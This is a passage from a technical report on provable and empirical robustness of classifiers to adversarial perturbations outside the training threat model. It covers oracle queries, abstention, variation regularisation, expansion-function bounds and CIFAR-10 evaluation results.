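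The algorithm stops only if the online learner eventually stops making mistakes. The Littlestone dimension of the classifier class H, written lit(H), is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best online learner when some classifier in H agrees with all the labels. It is about log₂ n for a class of n thresholds, because the opponent can always ask about a point that splits the remaining thresholds roughly in half. It is infinite for the class of all thresholds on the real line.

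S has no role in Montasser and colleagues' algorithms or guarantees. Their main guarantee assumes the "realizable" case, in which some classifier in H has zero risk under T. For any T, CycleRobust then achieves L_T(f) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, using on the order of (lit(H) + log(1/δ))/ε examples and lit(H) queries per example. Without the realizability assumption, another of their algorithms gets within ε of twice the lowest risk in H, and a more resource-intensive one removes the factor of two.

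Montasser and colleagues prove that for a class containing k thresholds, there is a data distribution on which every learner needs at least ½ log₂(k − 1) queries for some T, even if it knows the distribution. For a million thresholds, that is at least ten queries. The proof keeps the distribution fixed and makes T one of k candidates, each suited to a different threshold, much like T₁ and T₂ above. No amount of data can replace the queries, because the data distribution is the same for every candidate.

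A perfect oracle is hard to build. Somebody has to program T into it, so T can't be unknown to everyone, and a perfect search is intractable even for simple sets. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge both problems and study imperfect attackers too. If the attacker doesn't adapt over time, the learner can achieve a low error rate against that attacker's future attacks. This is weaker than a bound on L_T(f), since a better search of the same T might succeed more often.

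They also consider a live attacker who may adapt. After each attack, the learner sees the altered input and its correct label and can update the classifier. In the realizable case, the best online learner suffers at most lit(H) successful attacks, whatever T is. For a million thresholds, this limit is about 20, and an attacker can succeed at least 10 times against any learner. The defender learns about T from the attacks, as in continual adaptive robustness.

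### A known family of candidates

Designers often know something about T, for example that it is an ℓ2 ball of unknown radius. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, assume that T belongs to a known family of threat models. The easiest case is a totally ordered family, in which one of any two members contains the other, as with balls of different radii in a single norm. (Their own condition is slightly weaker. One threat model counts as larger than another if, for every classifier in H, it can change the answer wherever the other can.)

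For a totally ordered family, examples alone are enough if some classifier in H has zero risk under T and H has a finite VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line have a VC dimension of 1, although their Littlestone dimension is infinite. The learner needs on the order of d·2^d·log(1/δ)/ε examples.

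The learner finds the largest member of the family for which some classifier in H still makes no errors on the training sample, then trains against that member. T meets this condition by assumption, so the chosen threat model is at least as large as T. The learner has enlarged S until the adversary is foreseen. In the two-point example, if the family consists of balls of every radius and H consists of thresholds, the largest radius that meets the condition is 1, ignoring endpoints. Only the threshold at 0 makes no errors at that radius, so the learner picks the right classifier for T without knowing that T has radius 0.6.

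The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that a perfect classifier exists. Suppose the radius of T is either 0.6 or 1.5. The lowest possible risk is zero at radius 0.6 and 0.5 at radius 1.5, where a classifier achieves it by giving the same label to every input within reach. Any classifier that makes no errors at radius 0.6 fails on both points at radius 1.5, so its risk there is 0.5 above the minimum. Any other classifier has a risk of at least 0.5 at radius 0.6, where the minimum is zero. A learner with only examples can't tell which radius applies, so it can't guarantee a near-optimal result.

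The table lists what Lechner and colleagues prove for classes with a finite VC dimension. "Can fail" means that for some class and family, no learner succeeds.

| Family that contains T | Perfect classifier in H? | Examples alone | With attack oracle | With abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordered family | yes | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| One ordered family | not necessarily | can fail | succeeds | no result |
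| Union of k ordered families | yes | can fail | succeeds | succeeds |
| All threat models | yes | can fail | can fail | succeeds if H has a finite disagreement coefficient |

If a designer knows that T is an ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball but not which one or its radius, the possible targets form a union of k ordered families with k = 4. Examples alone can fail for a union of ordered families, as with T₁ and T₂, because each is trivially an ordered family by itself but neither contains the other.

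Another example with two points, at −3 and 3, shows the failure with an oracle. The adversary's reach from each point can be any number. If the two reaches add up to exactly 6, only one threshold has zero risk, and every other threshold has a risk of 0.5. A finite number of queries can narrow down the position of the zero-risk threshold but can't identify it.

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) extends the known family to a setting with no data distribution. In each round, the learner predicts the label of an altered input, then sees the original input and the correct label. The adversary chooses both the originals and the changes. If T belongs to a finite known family, the upper bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of candidates, which only doubles when that number grows from a thousand to a million. A designer can therefore include many candidates, but T must still be one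 of them.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) relaxes the learner's goal instead. It requires the learner's risk under an "actual" threat model to be close to the best achievable risk under a larger "reference" model. This suits a designer who is unsure of the exact boundary of T, but it gives no protection against an adversary who goes beyond the actual threat model.

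### Permission to abstain

T₁ and T₂ forced an error because every classifier had to assign a label to the input 0. A model that may abstain can avoid choosing a label. Lechner and colleagues define an adversarial abstention loss, which penalizes a wrong label anywhere in T(x) and abstention on the original x, but not abstention on an altered input.

One of their algorithms works for every T at once. It keeps all the classifiers in H that make no errors on the training sample, and predicts a label only when they all agree. If H contains a perfect classifier for T, that classifier is among those kept, so any label they all agree on for an input in T(x) is correct.

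The drawback is that the model may also abstain on unaltered inputs. Lechner and colleagues bound this abstention using the disagreement coefficient θ, which measures the size of the region where near-optimal classifiers disagree, relative to their distance from the best classifier. If θ is finite, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))·(θ/ε)² examples are enough.

In the two-point example, every threshold between −1 and 1 fits the data, so the model abstains on all inputs between the two points. Its abstention loss is zero for every T that some threshold can withstand, even though an adversary who moves each input inward by 0.01 can make it abstain every time. If the learner trains on S and keeps only the thresholds with L_S = 0, those between −0.6 and 0.6 remain, and the adversary must move an input by more than 0.4 to cause an abstention. The model then answers correctly throughout S and at worst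 abstains outside it.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, aim for similar behaviour in neural networks. They train only on ℓ∞ changes, but teach the network to become less confident as the change δ grows. For K classes, the training target is

λ × (probability 1 for the correct label) + (1 − λ) × (probability 1/K for every label),

where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖_∞/ε))^ρ and ε is the radius of the training ball. With ρ = 10, λ has already fallen to about 0.001 halfway to the edge. At test time, the model rejects inputs on which its confidence is below a threshold, set so that it rejects at most 1% of the unaltered pictures that it classifies correctly.

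Stutz and colleagues tested this method with seven attacks for each ℓp threat model, all designed to find confident errors, using up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps. The method was more robust than ordinary adversarial training to larger ℓ∞ changes and to ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 changes (ℓ0 limits how many coordinates change). This is good experimental evidence but not a guarantee, because the method relies on the network staying unsure outside the training ball, and the training objective doesn't force it to. A network could be unsure at the edge of S and confidently wrong just beyond it. The paper includes a proof for a two-point problem in which the training ball around one point contains the other. There, the method can label both points correctly, while ordinary adversarial training mislabels the rarer one. The proof doesn't address unseen attacks.

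Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee that needs no threat model at all. Training inputs come from a distribution P and test inputs from any other distribution Q. A fixed classifier in a class of VC dimension d determines the correct labels for both. The learner receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, then chooses a classifier and the inputs on which it will answer. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

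(share of P rejected) + (share of Q answered wrongly) ≤ ε.

The paper's algorithm, Rejectron, achieves this with ε on the order of √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better. Ordinary learning, where P = Q, achieves d/n. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 1% and d/n is 0.01%, so allowing an arbitrary Q makes the guarantee much weaker.

Rejectron first trains a classifier h. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs, and rejects every input on which the two differ. It repeats this search until it finds no more such classifiers. Rejectron needs the unlabelled test inputs because an adversary who finds a single error can submit it thousands of times, and a learner can detect that cluster only if it processes the whole batch together.

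The definition limits rejections only on inputs drawn from P. If all the test inputs are unlike the training data, the model can reject every one of them and still succeed. If an adversary turns a 3 into a 5, the correct answer in Goldwasser and colleagues' setting is 5, unlike in adversarial risk. This avoids the problem of changes that alter the true label, but it requires one labelling rule to hold for everything the adversary can submit.

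Many systems can't collect a batch of test inputs before answering. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream in which an adversary inserts arbitrary inputs among clean ones. The learner answers or abstains on each input and then sees the correct label. The labels again come from a fixed classifier in a class of VC dimension d. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input is clean.

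If the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs, then for any β > 0 it can limit its mistakes over n rounds to d·log(1 + β)/log(4/3) and its expected abstentions on clean inputs to 2n/β. With d = 1 and both n and β equal to a million, the limits are 48 mistakes and an expected two abstentions, however many inputs the adversary inserts. If the learner doesn't know the distribution and the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, the best possible result is on the order of n^α mistakes and d·n^(1−α) abstentions, where the designer chooses α. With d = 1 and α = 1/2, a million rounds would bring roughly a thousand of each. Knowing the distribution therefore greatly helps a learner that may abstain, although it made no difference in the two-point example, where the learner had to answer every time.

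## Bounding the loss gap with assumptions about the model

The learners in the previous section had extra help, such as an attack oracle, a list of candidate targets or permission to abstain. Dai and colleagues give the learner only S and a sample, and restrict the model instead. The two-point example suggests why this could work. Its third classifier was perfect on S but failed on T because its answer flipped as soon as an input left S. If a model's output can only change gradually, its loss just outside S can't be much higher than its loss inside.

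### The variation bound

Dai and colleagues split the model f into two parts. A feature extractor h turns the input into a list of numbers, and a classifier g turns those numbers into one score per class (the logits), so f(x) = g(h(x)). The variation of h over a threat model N is

V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

For each input, we find the two members of N(x) whose features are furthest apart, then average that distance over the data distribution, without using the labels.

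The bound also depends on two Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant c if its output never moves more than c times as far as its input. Let σ be a Lipschitz constant of g, and let ρ be a Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the logits. For cross-entropy, ρ = √2. The zero–one loss has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so the theorem doesn't bound failure rates directly.

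Suppose S ⊆ T. For a labelled input (x, y), let x_T be the most damaging member of T(x) and x_S the most damaging member of S(x).

1. The gap at this input is ℓ(f(x_T), y) − ℓ(f(x_S), y).
2. Since the loss has Lipschitz constant ρ, the gap is at most ρ‖f(x_T) − f(x_S)‖₂.
3. Since g has Lipschitz constant σ, the gap is at most ρσ‖h(x_T) − h(x_S)‖₂.
4. Since S(x) ⊆ T(x), both x_T and x_S belong to T(x). The distance in step 3 is therefore at most the largest feature distance between any two members of T(x).
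5. Averaging over the data distribution gives L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσ V(h, T).

Dai and colleagues state this result for learning algorithms in Theorem 4.2. If, with probability at least 1 − δ, an algorithm produces a model with V(h, T) ≤ ε(T, m), then ρσε(T, m) is a valid allowance in Definition 3.6.

Step 4 makes the bound much looser because it removes S from the right-hand side. The bound is the same whether S is nearly as large as T or contains only x. When S = T, the gap is zero but the bound is still ρσV(h, S).

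### Expansion functions

A learner that doesn't know T can't measure V(h, T) either. Dai and colleagues therefore assume a link between the variation over T and the variation over S, in the form of an expansion function s with three properties:

- s is increasing, and s(z) ≥ z for every z ≥ 0;
- s(0) = 0, and s(z) approaches 0 as z does;
- V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h in the class.

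Combining the third property with Theorem 4.2 gives Corollary 4.4:

L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f) + ρσ s(V(h, S)).

The learner can estimate V(h, S). Because s is increasing, reducing V(h, S) never raises the bound's last term, whatever T is, as long as some expansion function exists. The learner can therefore try to lower the bound without knowing T or s, although it can't calculate the bound's value.

When S = T, s(z) = z is an expansion function. Proposition 4.6 covers the opposite extreme, ordinary training, where S(x) = {x}. Features are then compared only on unaltered images, so V(h, S) = 0 for every h, no matter how far an attacker could move the features. An expansion function would need s(0) ≥ V(h, T), but s(0) must be 0, and V(h, T) is positive for almost any useful h. So no expansion function exists unless every extractor in the class is constant on each T(x).

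The same failure can occur when S is larger. In the two-point example, S allows moves of up to 0.4 and T allows 0.6. Let h be zero except for a triangular bump of height 1 between 0.4 and 0.6. The bump lies outside S(−1) and S(1), so V(h, S) = 0. But T(1) includes the top of the bump, so V(h, T) = 0.5. A ReLU network with three hidden units can produce this bump, so no expansion function exists for any class that includes such networks.

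Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether expansion functions exist for neural networks. They suggest that networks may behave like linear models because they are piecewise linear, but the bump is piecewise linear too. The architecture alone therefore doesn't establish that a network has an expansion function, so claiming that one exists requires an assumption about which models training produces.

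### A tighter bound that keeps S

In an appendix, Dai and colleagues recover what step 4 gave away. For each member of T(x), find the member of S(x) with the closest features, and record the distance between the two. The largest of these distances is the directed Hausdorff distance from T(x) to S(x) in feature space,

H(T(x), S(x)) = max over x₁ in T(x) of [ min over x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

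By Theorem B.2, L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσ E[H(T(x), S(x))]. This holds because the loss at x_S, the worst in S(x), is at least the loss at x_T's nearest neighbour in S(x). The gap is therefore at most the difference between the losses at x_T and this neighbour, and their features are at most H apart.

For h(z) = wz, with w > 0 and radii of 0.4 for S(x) and 0.6 for T(x), the two ends of T(x) are 1.2 apart, so V(h, T) = 1.2w. The points of T(x) farthest from S(x) are 0.2 away, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.2w. The Hausdorff bound is therefore six times smaller, before multiplying either by the Lipschitz constants. An expansion function doesn't help here, because V(h, S) = 0.8w and the best one, s(z) = 1.5z, gives 1.2w again.

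We can compare both bounds with the actual gap in logistic regression with score wz, where both Lipschitz constants are 1. With w = 1, the worst score in the correct direction is 0.6 under S and 0.4 under T. The losses are 0.437 and 0.513, so the gap is about 0.08, compared with bounds of 0.2 and 1.2.

Dai and colleagues state Theorem B.2 for S ⊆ T, but their proof doesn't need the inclusion, because the expression doesn't change in the line where they cite it. The bound therefore also holds when neither set contains the other, as with ℓ∞ changes and StAdv. If T ⊆ S, every member of T(x) is its own nearest neighbour in S(x), so the distance is zero and the theorem reduces to L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f), the guarantee for a foreseen adversary.

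The Hausdorff bound is harder to use in training because the Hausdorff distance from T(x) to S(x) depends on T, and the learner can't measure a corresponding quantity on S alone. Finding the distance between two members of S(x) requires only S.

### Linear feature extractors

Theorem 4.7 gives a case in which expansion functions do exist. It considers a class of models of the form h(x) = Wx + b, where W is a matrix. The singular values of W describe how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and its condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. If S is an ℓp ball, U is an ℓq ball, T = S ∪ U and every W in the class has a condition number of at most B, then there is an expansion function of the form s(z) = cz.

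The appendix also gives slopes c for a larger ball in the same norm. For ℓ∞ balls of radius ε₁ and ε₂ in d dimensions, the slope is

c = √d × B × ε₂/ε₁.

With 3,072 coordinates and twice the radius, this is about 111B. Since B is at least 1, the formula allows variation to grow 111-fold or more.

The variation exactly doubles when the radius grows from 8/255 to 16/255. Halving the changes to any two inputs in the larger ball gives two inputs in the smaller ball, and because h is linear, their features are exactly half as far apart. The same argument works in reverse, so V(h, T) = 2V(h, S) for every W, and c = 2 is enough. It is still enough if pictures are clipped to valid brightness values, because halving the change between two valid pictures gives another valid picture, so the variation at most doubles.

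The published slope is loose because its proof bounds the two variations separately. The proof uses the largest singular value and a factor of √d to bound V(h, T) from above, and the smallest singular value to bound V(h, S) from below. Even with separate bounds, the condition number is unnecessary for p ≥ 2, because an ℓp ball then contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. The variation over S is therefore at least 2ε₁ times the largest singular value, and B cancels out.

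The factor of √d matters when the norm changes. Dai and colleagues drew 100 random linear extractors and measured how much variation grew when the radius increased from 0.01 to 0.05. When the ball also changed from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, the smallest valid slope was about 21 with 25 coordinates and 39 with 100, compared with theoretical limits without B of 25 and 50. When both balls used the same norm, the slopes were between 4.87 and 5.02, and the exact answer is 5. Clipping could explain the values below 5 but not those above it, so the numerical search for the most distant pair must have been slightly inaccurate.

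### Variation regularisation

Corollary 4.4 suggests a training objective that reduces both of its terms:

min over f of (1/m) × the sum over i of [ max over x′ in S(x_i) of ℓ(f(x′), y_i) + λ × max over x′, x″ in S(x_i) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ].

The first part is adversarial training, and the second is the empirical variation over S, weighted by λ ≥ 0. In most of their experiments, Dai and colleagues take h to be the whole network, so the features are the logits, g is the identity and σ = 1.

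The program estimates the second maximum with another PGD search, which starts from two random points in S(x) and moves both to increase the distance between their features. This adds computation to training.

Variation regularisation is similar in form to earlier regularisers. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, penalises differences between the model's outputs on an original picture and an altered one. Adversarial logit pairing penalises the distance between the logits of an original picture and its adversarial example. Variation regularisation applies to any pair of pictures in S(x), whether or not either one fools the model.

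Variation is an imperfect measure of robustness because it depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing all of a model's logits by five also divides its variation by five, but it doesn't change any predicted label, so the failure rate under every threat model stays the same. The loss term limits this rescaling, since smaller logits make the model less confident and raise the cross-entropy on images it classifies correctly. But part of any reduction in variation may come from lower confidence, so the effect on robust accuracy has to be measured separately.

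### Slopes measured on networks

Dai and colleagues estimated expansion functions for ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. For each of the two training threat models, they trained 15 networks with different amounts of regularisation and measured each at 21 points, giving 315 pairs of V(h, S) and V(h, T). They then found the lowest line through the origin that lay above all the pairs. They repeated the measurement for the ℓp targets on 300 networks with random weights.

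| Training threat model S | Target threat model T | Slope, trained networks | Slope, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 1.72 | 1.50 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | S and ℓ2, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | StAdv | 1.29 | not measured |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | S and ℓ∞, 8/255 | 16.12 | 13.43 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv | 14.32 | not measured |

Most of these slopes are small, which is encouraging for the method. But they come only from the networks in the sample, while the third property of an expansion function applies to every h in the class. The 315 measurements also come from only 15 training runs, so they are less informative than 315 independent measurements would be.

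A straight line can also fit poorly. For 60 networks trained on StAdv with a bound of 0.03, the lowest valid line to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 had a slope of 28.61. Dai and colleagues note that the points rose much more steeply near zero than further out, so two line segments would fit better. This is a problem for regularisation on StAdv, which pushes V(h, S) towards zero, where even a small remaining variation over S allows a relatively large variation over T.

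### Predicted and measured losses

With a slope c, the corollary predicts that the target loss is at most L_S(f) + √2 × c × V(h, S), if the loss is cross-entropy and the features are the logits. Dai and colleagues compared this prediction with the losses that they measured. The first ℓ∞ model, for example, had a loss of 0.93 under S and a variation of 4.90, so the prediction for ℓ∞ changes of 16/255 is

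0.93 + √2 × 1.72 × 4.90 ≈ 12.85.

The table gives all twelve comparisons. "Plain" means without variation regularisation.

| S | Target | Predicted, plain | Measured, plain | Predicted, regularised | Measured, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | StAdv | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
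| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv | 16.51 | 12.26 | 4.88 | 2.10 |

Regularisation brings the prediction much closer to the measured loss for the first target. It cuts the variation of the ℓ∞ model from 4.90 to 0.98, and the prediction falls from 12.85 to 3.64. The measured loss also falls, from 2.44 to 1.76, although the loss under S rises from 0.93 to 1.26.

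The predictions are still too loose to guarantee anything useful. A model that gives each of the ten classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of log 10 ≈ 2.30 under any attack, so a limit of 12.85 is far above the loss from guessing. The failure rate is at most the loss divided by 0.69, because a misclassified picture has a cross-entropy of at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. All twelve predictions are above 0.69, so none of them limits the failure rate to less than 100%.

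The predicted order of the targets is also wrong: for both training threat models, with and without regularisation, the prediction is higher for the ℓ∞ target than for StAdv, but the measured loss is higher for StAdv. Dai and colleagues say the bounds can be quite loose and may not predict unforeseen loss well. They attribute the large error for the plain ℓ∞ model to the straight line, which becomes looser at high variation, and suggest a logarithmic curve instead.

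The bound is also loose because it uses variation rather than Hausdorff distance. If the network were linear, doubling the ℓ∞ radius would put every member of T(x) within V(h, S)/2 of S(x) in feature space. The predictions for the first row would then be about 4.4 and 1.95, much closer to the measured 2.44 and 1.76. But this calculation isn't a bound for a real network. For an ℓ2 radius of 1, it gives 1.19 and 0.99, well below the measured losses.

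### Two predictions below the true loss

The published predictions for ℓ2 changes of 1 are also too low, at 1.91 against a measured loss of 1.93, and 1.16 against 1.51. The true loss is at least as high as the measured loss, so a valid upper bound can't be lower than the measured loss. Dai and colleagues don't comment on these two rows. Their tables list the size of each difference without its sign, which makes the reversal easy to miss.

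In the regularised model, the loss rises by 0.66 between S and T. By Theorem 4.2, the variation over T must then be at least 0.66/√2 ≈ 0.47, but the measured slope and variation over S allow only 1.14 × 0.20 ≈ 0.23. Rounding doesn't explain this discrepancy, so assuming the theorem holds, at least one of the measurements must be wrong.

The most likely cause is the search for the most distant pair in the ℓ2 ball, which, like any attack, can only underestimate the maximum. The slopes in the earlier table also look inconsistent. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74. If the measurements were exact, then for at least one network, variation would grow by at most 14% as the ℓ2 radius doubled from 0.5 to 1, then at least 14-fold between 1 and 1.74. Such a jump is hard to believe. It seems more likely that the search found poor pairs in the ℓ2 balls and better ones in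 the ℓ∞ ball.

The published algorithm may explain this. It moves each point by a fixed step size times the gradient, whereas ℓ2 attacks usually rescale the gradient to a fixed length first. If the code also omits the rescaling and the gradients are small, the two points stay close to their random starting points. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions mostly miss the few directions to which the features respond strongly, so the search would underestimate the variation.

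The attack on S may also have underestimated L_S(f), but the true value would have to be about 1.19 instead of 0.85 to account for the regularised model. The losses and variations may come from different checkpoints or images, or the table may contain a misprint. The obvious first check would be to recompute the variation with a stronger search.

### Two attacks with no inclusion

The 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues gives a bound for any two threat models C₁ and C₂. For a model f, let r₁(x) be the largest distance between the logits of x and those of any member of C₁(x), and define r₂(x) in the same way for C₂. Let L₁(f) be the larger of the two adversarial risks and L₂(f) the smaller. Suppose that the loss has Lipschitz constant M₁ and is always between 0 and M₂. According to Theorem 3.1, for m independent examples and with probability at least 1 − δ,

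L₁(f) − L₂(f) ≤ M₁ × (1/m) × the sum over i of [ r₁(x_i) + r₂(x_i) ] + M₂ √(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

The first term comes from comparing each worst-case picture with the unaltered one. The worst picture in C₁(x) has logits within r₁(x) of the original's, and the worst in C₂(x) has logits within r₂(x), so their logits are at most r₁(x) + r₂(x) apart. The second term accounts for sampling error and is about 0.014M₂ at 95% confidence for a model fixed in advance and 10,000 test pictures.

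Neither of the usual losses meets both conditions without some care. The zero–one loss is not Lipschitz, and cross-entropy, as Dai and colleagues note in a footnote, is not bounded. There are at least three ways around this:

- Cap the cross-entropy at a chosen value, such as 5. The capped loss keeps the Lipschitz constant √2, and M₂ = 5.
- Use cross-entropy on valid pictures only. A network's logits are then bounded, so its cross-entropy is too, but M₂ depends on the network and may be large.
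- Use a ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong label, falls in a straight line as the correct logit's lead over the next highest grows from 0 to γ, and is 0 beyond that. Its Lipschitz constant is √2/γ and M₂ = 1.

The ramp loss is the most useful for classification because it is never below the zero–one loss, so an upper bound on the ramp risk under C₁ is also an upper bound on the failure rate. Choosing γ is a trade-off because a small γ makes M₁ large, while a large γ counts many correctly classified pictures as partial failures.

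Suppose r₁ averages 0.6 and r₂ averages 0.4. With the capped cross-entropy and 10,000 test pictures, the bound is √2 × (0.6 + 0.4) + 0.07 ≈ 1.48. To calculate it, the defender needs both attacks and an exact search for the largest logit distances, so they can't calculate the bound for an attack that nobody has described.

If C₂(x) contains x, the bound can also be lowered by removing r₂. L₂(f) is then at least the risk on unaltered pictures, so the gap is at most L₁(f) minus that risk, which depends only on r₁. In the example, this reduces the bound to about 0.92.

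Dai and colleagues propose adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, which adds λ times the average of r(x) for the training attack to the training loss. They argue that regularising on one attack should make a model more resilient to unforeseen ones. But if the new attack is more damaging than the training attack, the theorem's bound uses only r₁, the distance for the new attack, which the defender can't measure or train on. Reducing r₂, the distance for the training attack, then helps only if it also reduces r₁, which requires the same kind of link as an expansion function. The argument is stronger for fine-tuning after a new attack appears, because the defender then knows both attacks and can reduce both distances.

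The 2022 and 2025 penalties are closely related. The largest distance between two members of C(x) is at most 2r(x) and, if C(x) includes x, at least r(x). Driving either penalty to zero therefore drives the other to zero. The 2025 penalty is simpler because only one of the two points varies.

### Risk bounds from the training data

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, bound the risk under a chosen target without Lipschitz constants, an expansion function or extra test data. Their method depends on a restricted form of training instead. They start with support vector regression, which predicts a number y from an input u by fitting a band around a line. The prediction is correct if

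|y − w·u − b| ≤ γ,

where γ is half the width of the band. Training chooses w, b and γ to keep the band narrow and w small, with a penalty for every training point outside the band.

The adversary may move a point (u, y) anywhere in a region A around it, including by changing y. The adversarial risk is the probability that some point in the region lies outside the band. To make the model more robust, the designer adds a finite set Â of altered copies of each training point, called the design set, and requires the band to cover them too. In this report's terms, Â is the training threat model S and A is the target T. When Â is strictly inside A, the adversary is unforeseen.

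The bound depends on a single count, the adversarial complexity. This is the number of training points for which at least one of the following holds:

1. Some point in the region A lies outside the band.
2. Some point in the design set lies exactly on the edge of the band.

The first condition counts the failures on the training sample. This count alone would underestimate failures on new data, because the band was fitted to the training points. The second condition counts the points that determine the band, which measures how closely the model has adjusted to its data.

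Theorem 1 converts the count into lower and upper limits on the adversarial risk that hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − β, for every Â inside A. The data can follow any distribution in which y has a density given u. For a sample of N points and a count of k, both limits approach k/N as N grows. Campi and colleagues find the limits by solving a polynomial equation. They also give simpler formulas, but these produce much looser limits for small samples.

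Their synthetic example has 500 points from a noisy curve, with β = 10⁻⁴. It uses a kernel, which replaces the line with a curve. Region A is a disk whose radius varies with u, up to 0.05. The designs inside A add the top, bottom, left and right points of each disk. The last design places these four points 50% further out.

| Design set | Penalty weight | Half-width of band | Adversarial complexity | Limits on adversarial risk |
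|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original points only | 4 | 0.377 | 24 | 1.6% to 11% |
| Original points only | 0.05 | 0.200 | 67 | 7.2% to 22% |
| Inside A | 4 | 0.426 | 7 | 0% to 5.5% |
| Inside A | 0.05 | 0.247 | 32 | 2.5% to 13% |
| Partly outside A | 4 | 0.460 | 4 | at most 4.4% |

The first row describes a model designed with no adversary in mind. Of the 500 disks, 24 (4.8%) extend beyond the band, and the true adversarial risk is at most 11%. If the same 24 failures occurred on a separate test set of 500 points, Hoeffding's inequality would give a limit of 14.4% at the same confidence. Campi and colleagues therefore get a somewhat lower limit without collecting the extra points.

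Designing with four extra points per disk halves the upper limit on risk to 5.5% and widens the band by 13%. The intervals for these two models overlap, so the data don't prove that the robust one is safer. They do show that it is safer than the narrow band in the second row, because the lower limit on that band's risk is 7.2%.

In the last row, the design set is not inside A, and Theorem 2 gives only an upper limit. The count then also includes training points with a design copy outside the band. Such a point may be safe under A, because the adversary can't move it as far as the designer did, so a high count no longer implies a high risk. A robust model's risk when there is no attack also has only an upper limit, which is 3.9% for the model in the third row.

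Campi and colleagues thus provide a numerical limit on the failure rate under a target larger than the training threat model, which Dai and colleagues' bounds do not provide. But the designer still has to specify A. A designer can try several candidates for A with the same training data, although each limit has its own probability β of being wrong. With β = 10⁻⁴, the limits for a hundred candidates would all be valid with a probability of at least 99%.

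The theory extends to a broader family of optimisation problems, including a method that draws a boundary around a single class of pictures, such as warning signs. Deep networks trained by gradient descent do not obviously belong to this family, because training usually stops without finding an exact optimum.

The first condition can also be hard to check. For a ball and a straight band, the designer can find the nearest point on the edge of the band and compare its distance with the ball's radius. With a kernel, finding the nearest point may not be a convex problem, and Campi and colleagues suggest testing a grid of points in A if exact methods fail. If the grid misses a point outside the band, the count is too low, and the upper limit may be too low too.

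## Measuring robustness to a strictly larger threat model

Bounds for deep networks are mostly too loose to predict how well a model will withstand a stronger adversary, so researchers attack trained models and count the failures. These tests cover only the targets someone has thought of and programmed. Their results also depend on how well the attacks search and how the researchers chose their training settings.

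### The evaluation procedure

In the 2022 paper, Dai and colleagues test each model on the union S ∪ U instead of on the new threat model U alone, so that the target always contains S. The steps below follow their evaluation, except that step 2 is stricter than what they did:

1. Fix S, including its budget and brightness scale, and train only on S.
2. Choose the training epoch and all other settings using S alone, on pictures held back from the training data.
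3. For each new U, attack every test picture within S and within U, with several algorithms if possible.
4. Count a picture as robust under S ∪ U only if the model labels the original correctly and every attack fails.
5. Repeat the count for the union of S with all the new threat models.
6. Train with several random seeds, and report the mean and spread of the accuracy on unaltered pictures, under S and under each union.

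Step 4 requires a record for each image because the accuracy under S ∪ U cannot be calculated from the separate accuracies under S and U. It cannot exceed either of them, however, so readers can check published tables against this limit without running any code.

### Results for two training threat models

Dai and colleagues trained networks on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 or ℓ2 changes of 0.5, with and without variation regularisation, which penalises how far a model's outputs can move within S. They then added four threat models: ℓ∞ changes of 12/255, ℓ2 changes of 1, StAdv and Recolor. The table gives mean accuracy (%) over three seeds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where λ is the penalty's weight.

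| S | λ | Unaltered | S | S ∪ ℓ∞ | S ∪ ℓ2 | S ∪ StAdv | S ∪ Recolor | S ∪ all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0 | 88.29 | 67.15 | 6.77 | 35.40 | 1.21 | 66.99 | 0.52 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 1 | 84.71 | 67.39 | 13.62 | 41.14 | 33.70 | 67.29 | 11.58 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0 | 83.01 | 47.44 | 27.79 | 24.67 | 4.17 | 47.44 | 2.16 |
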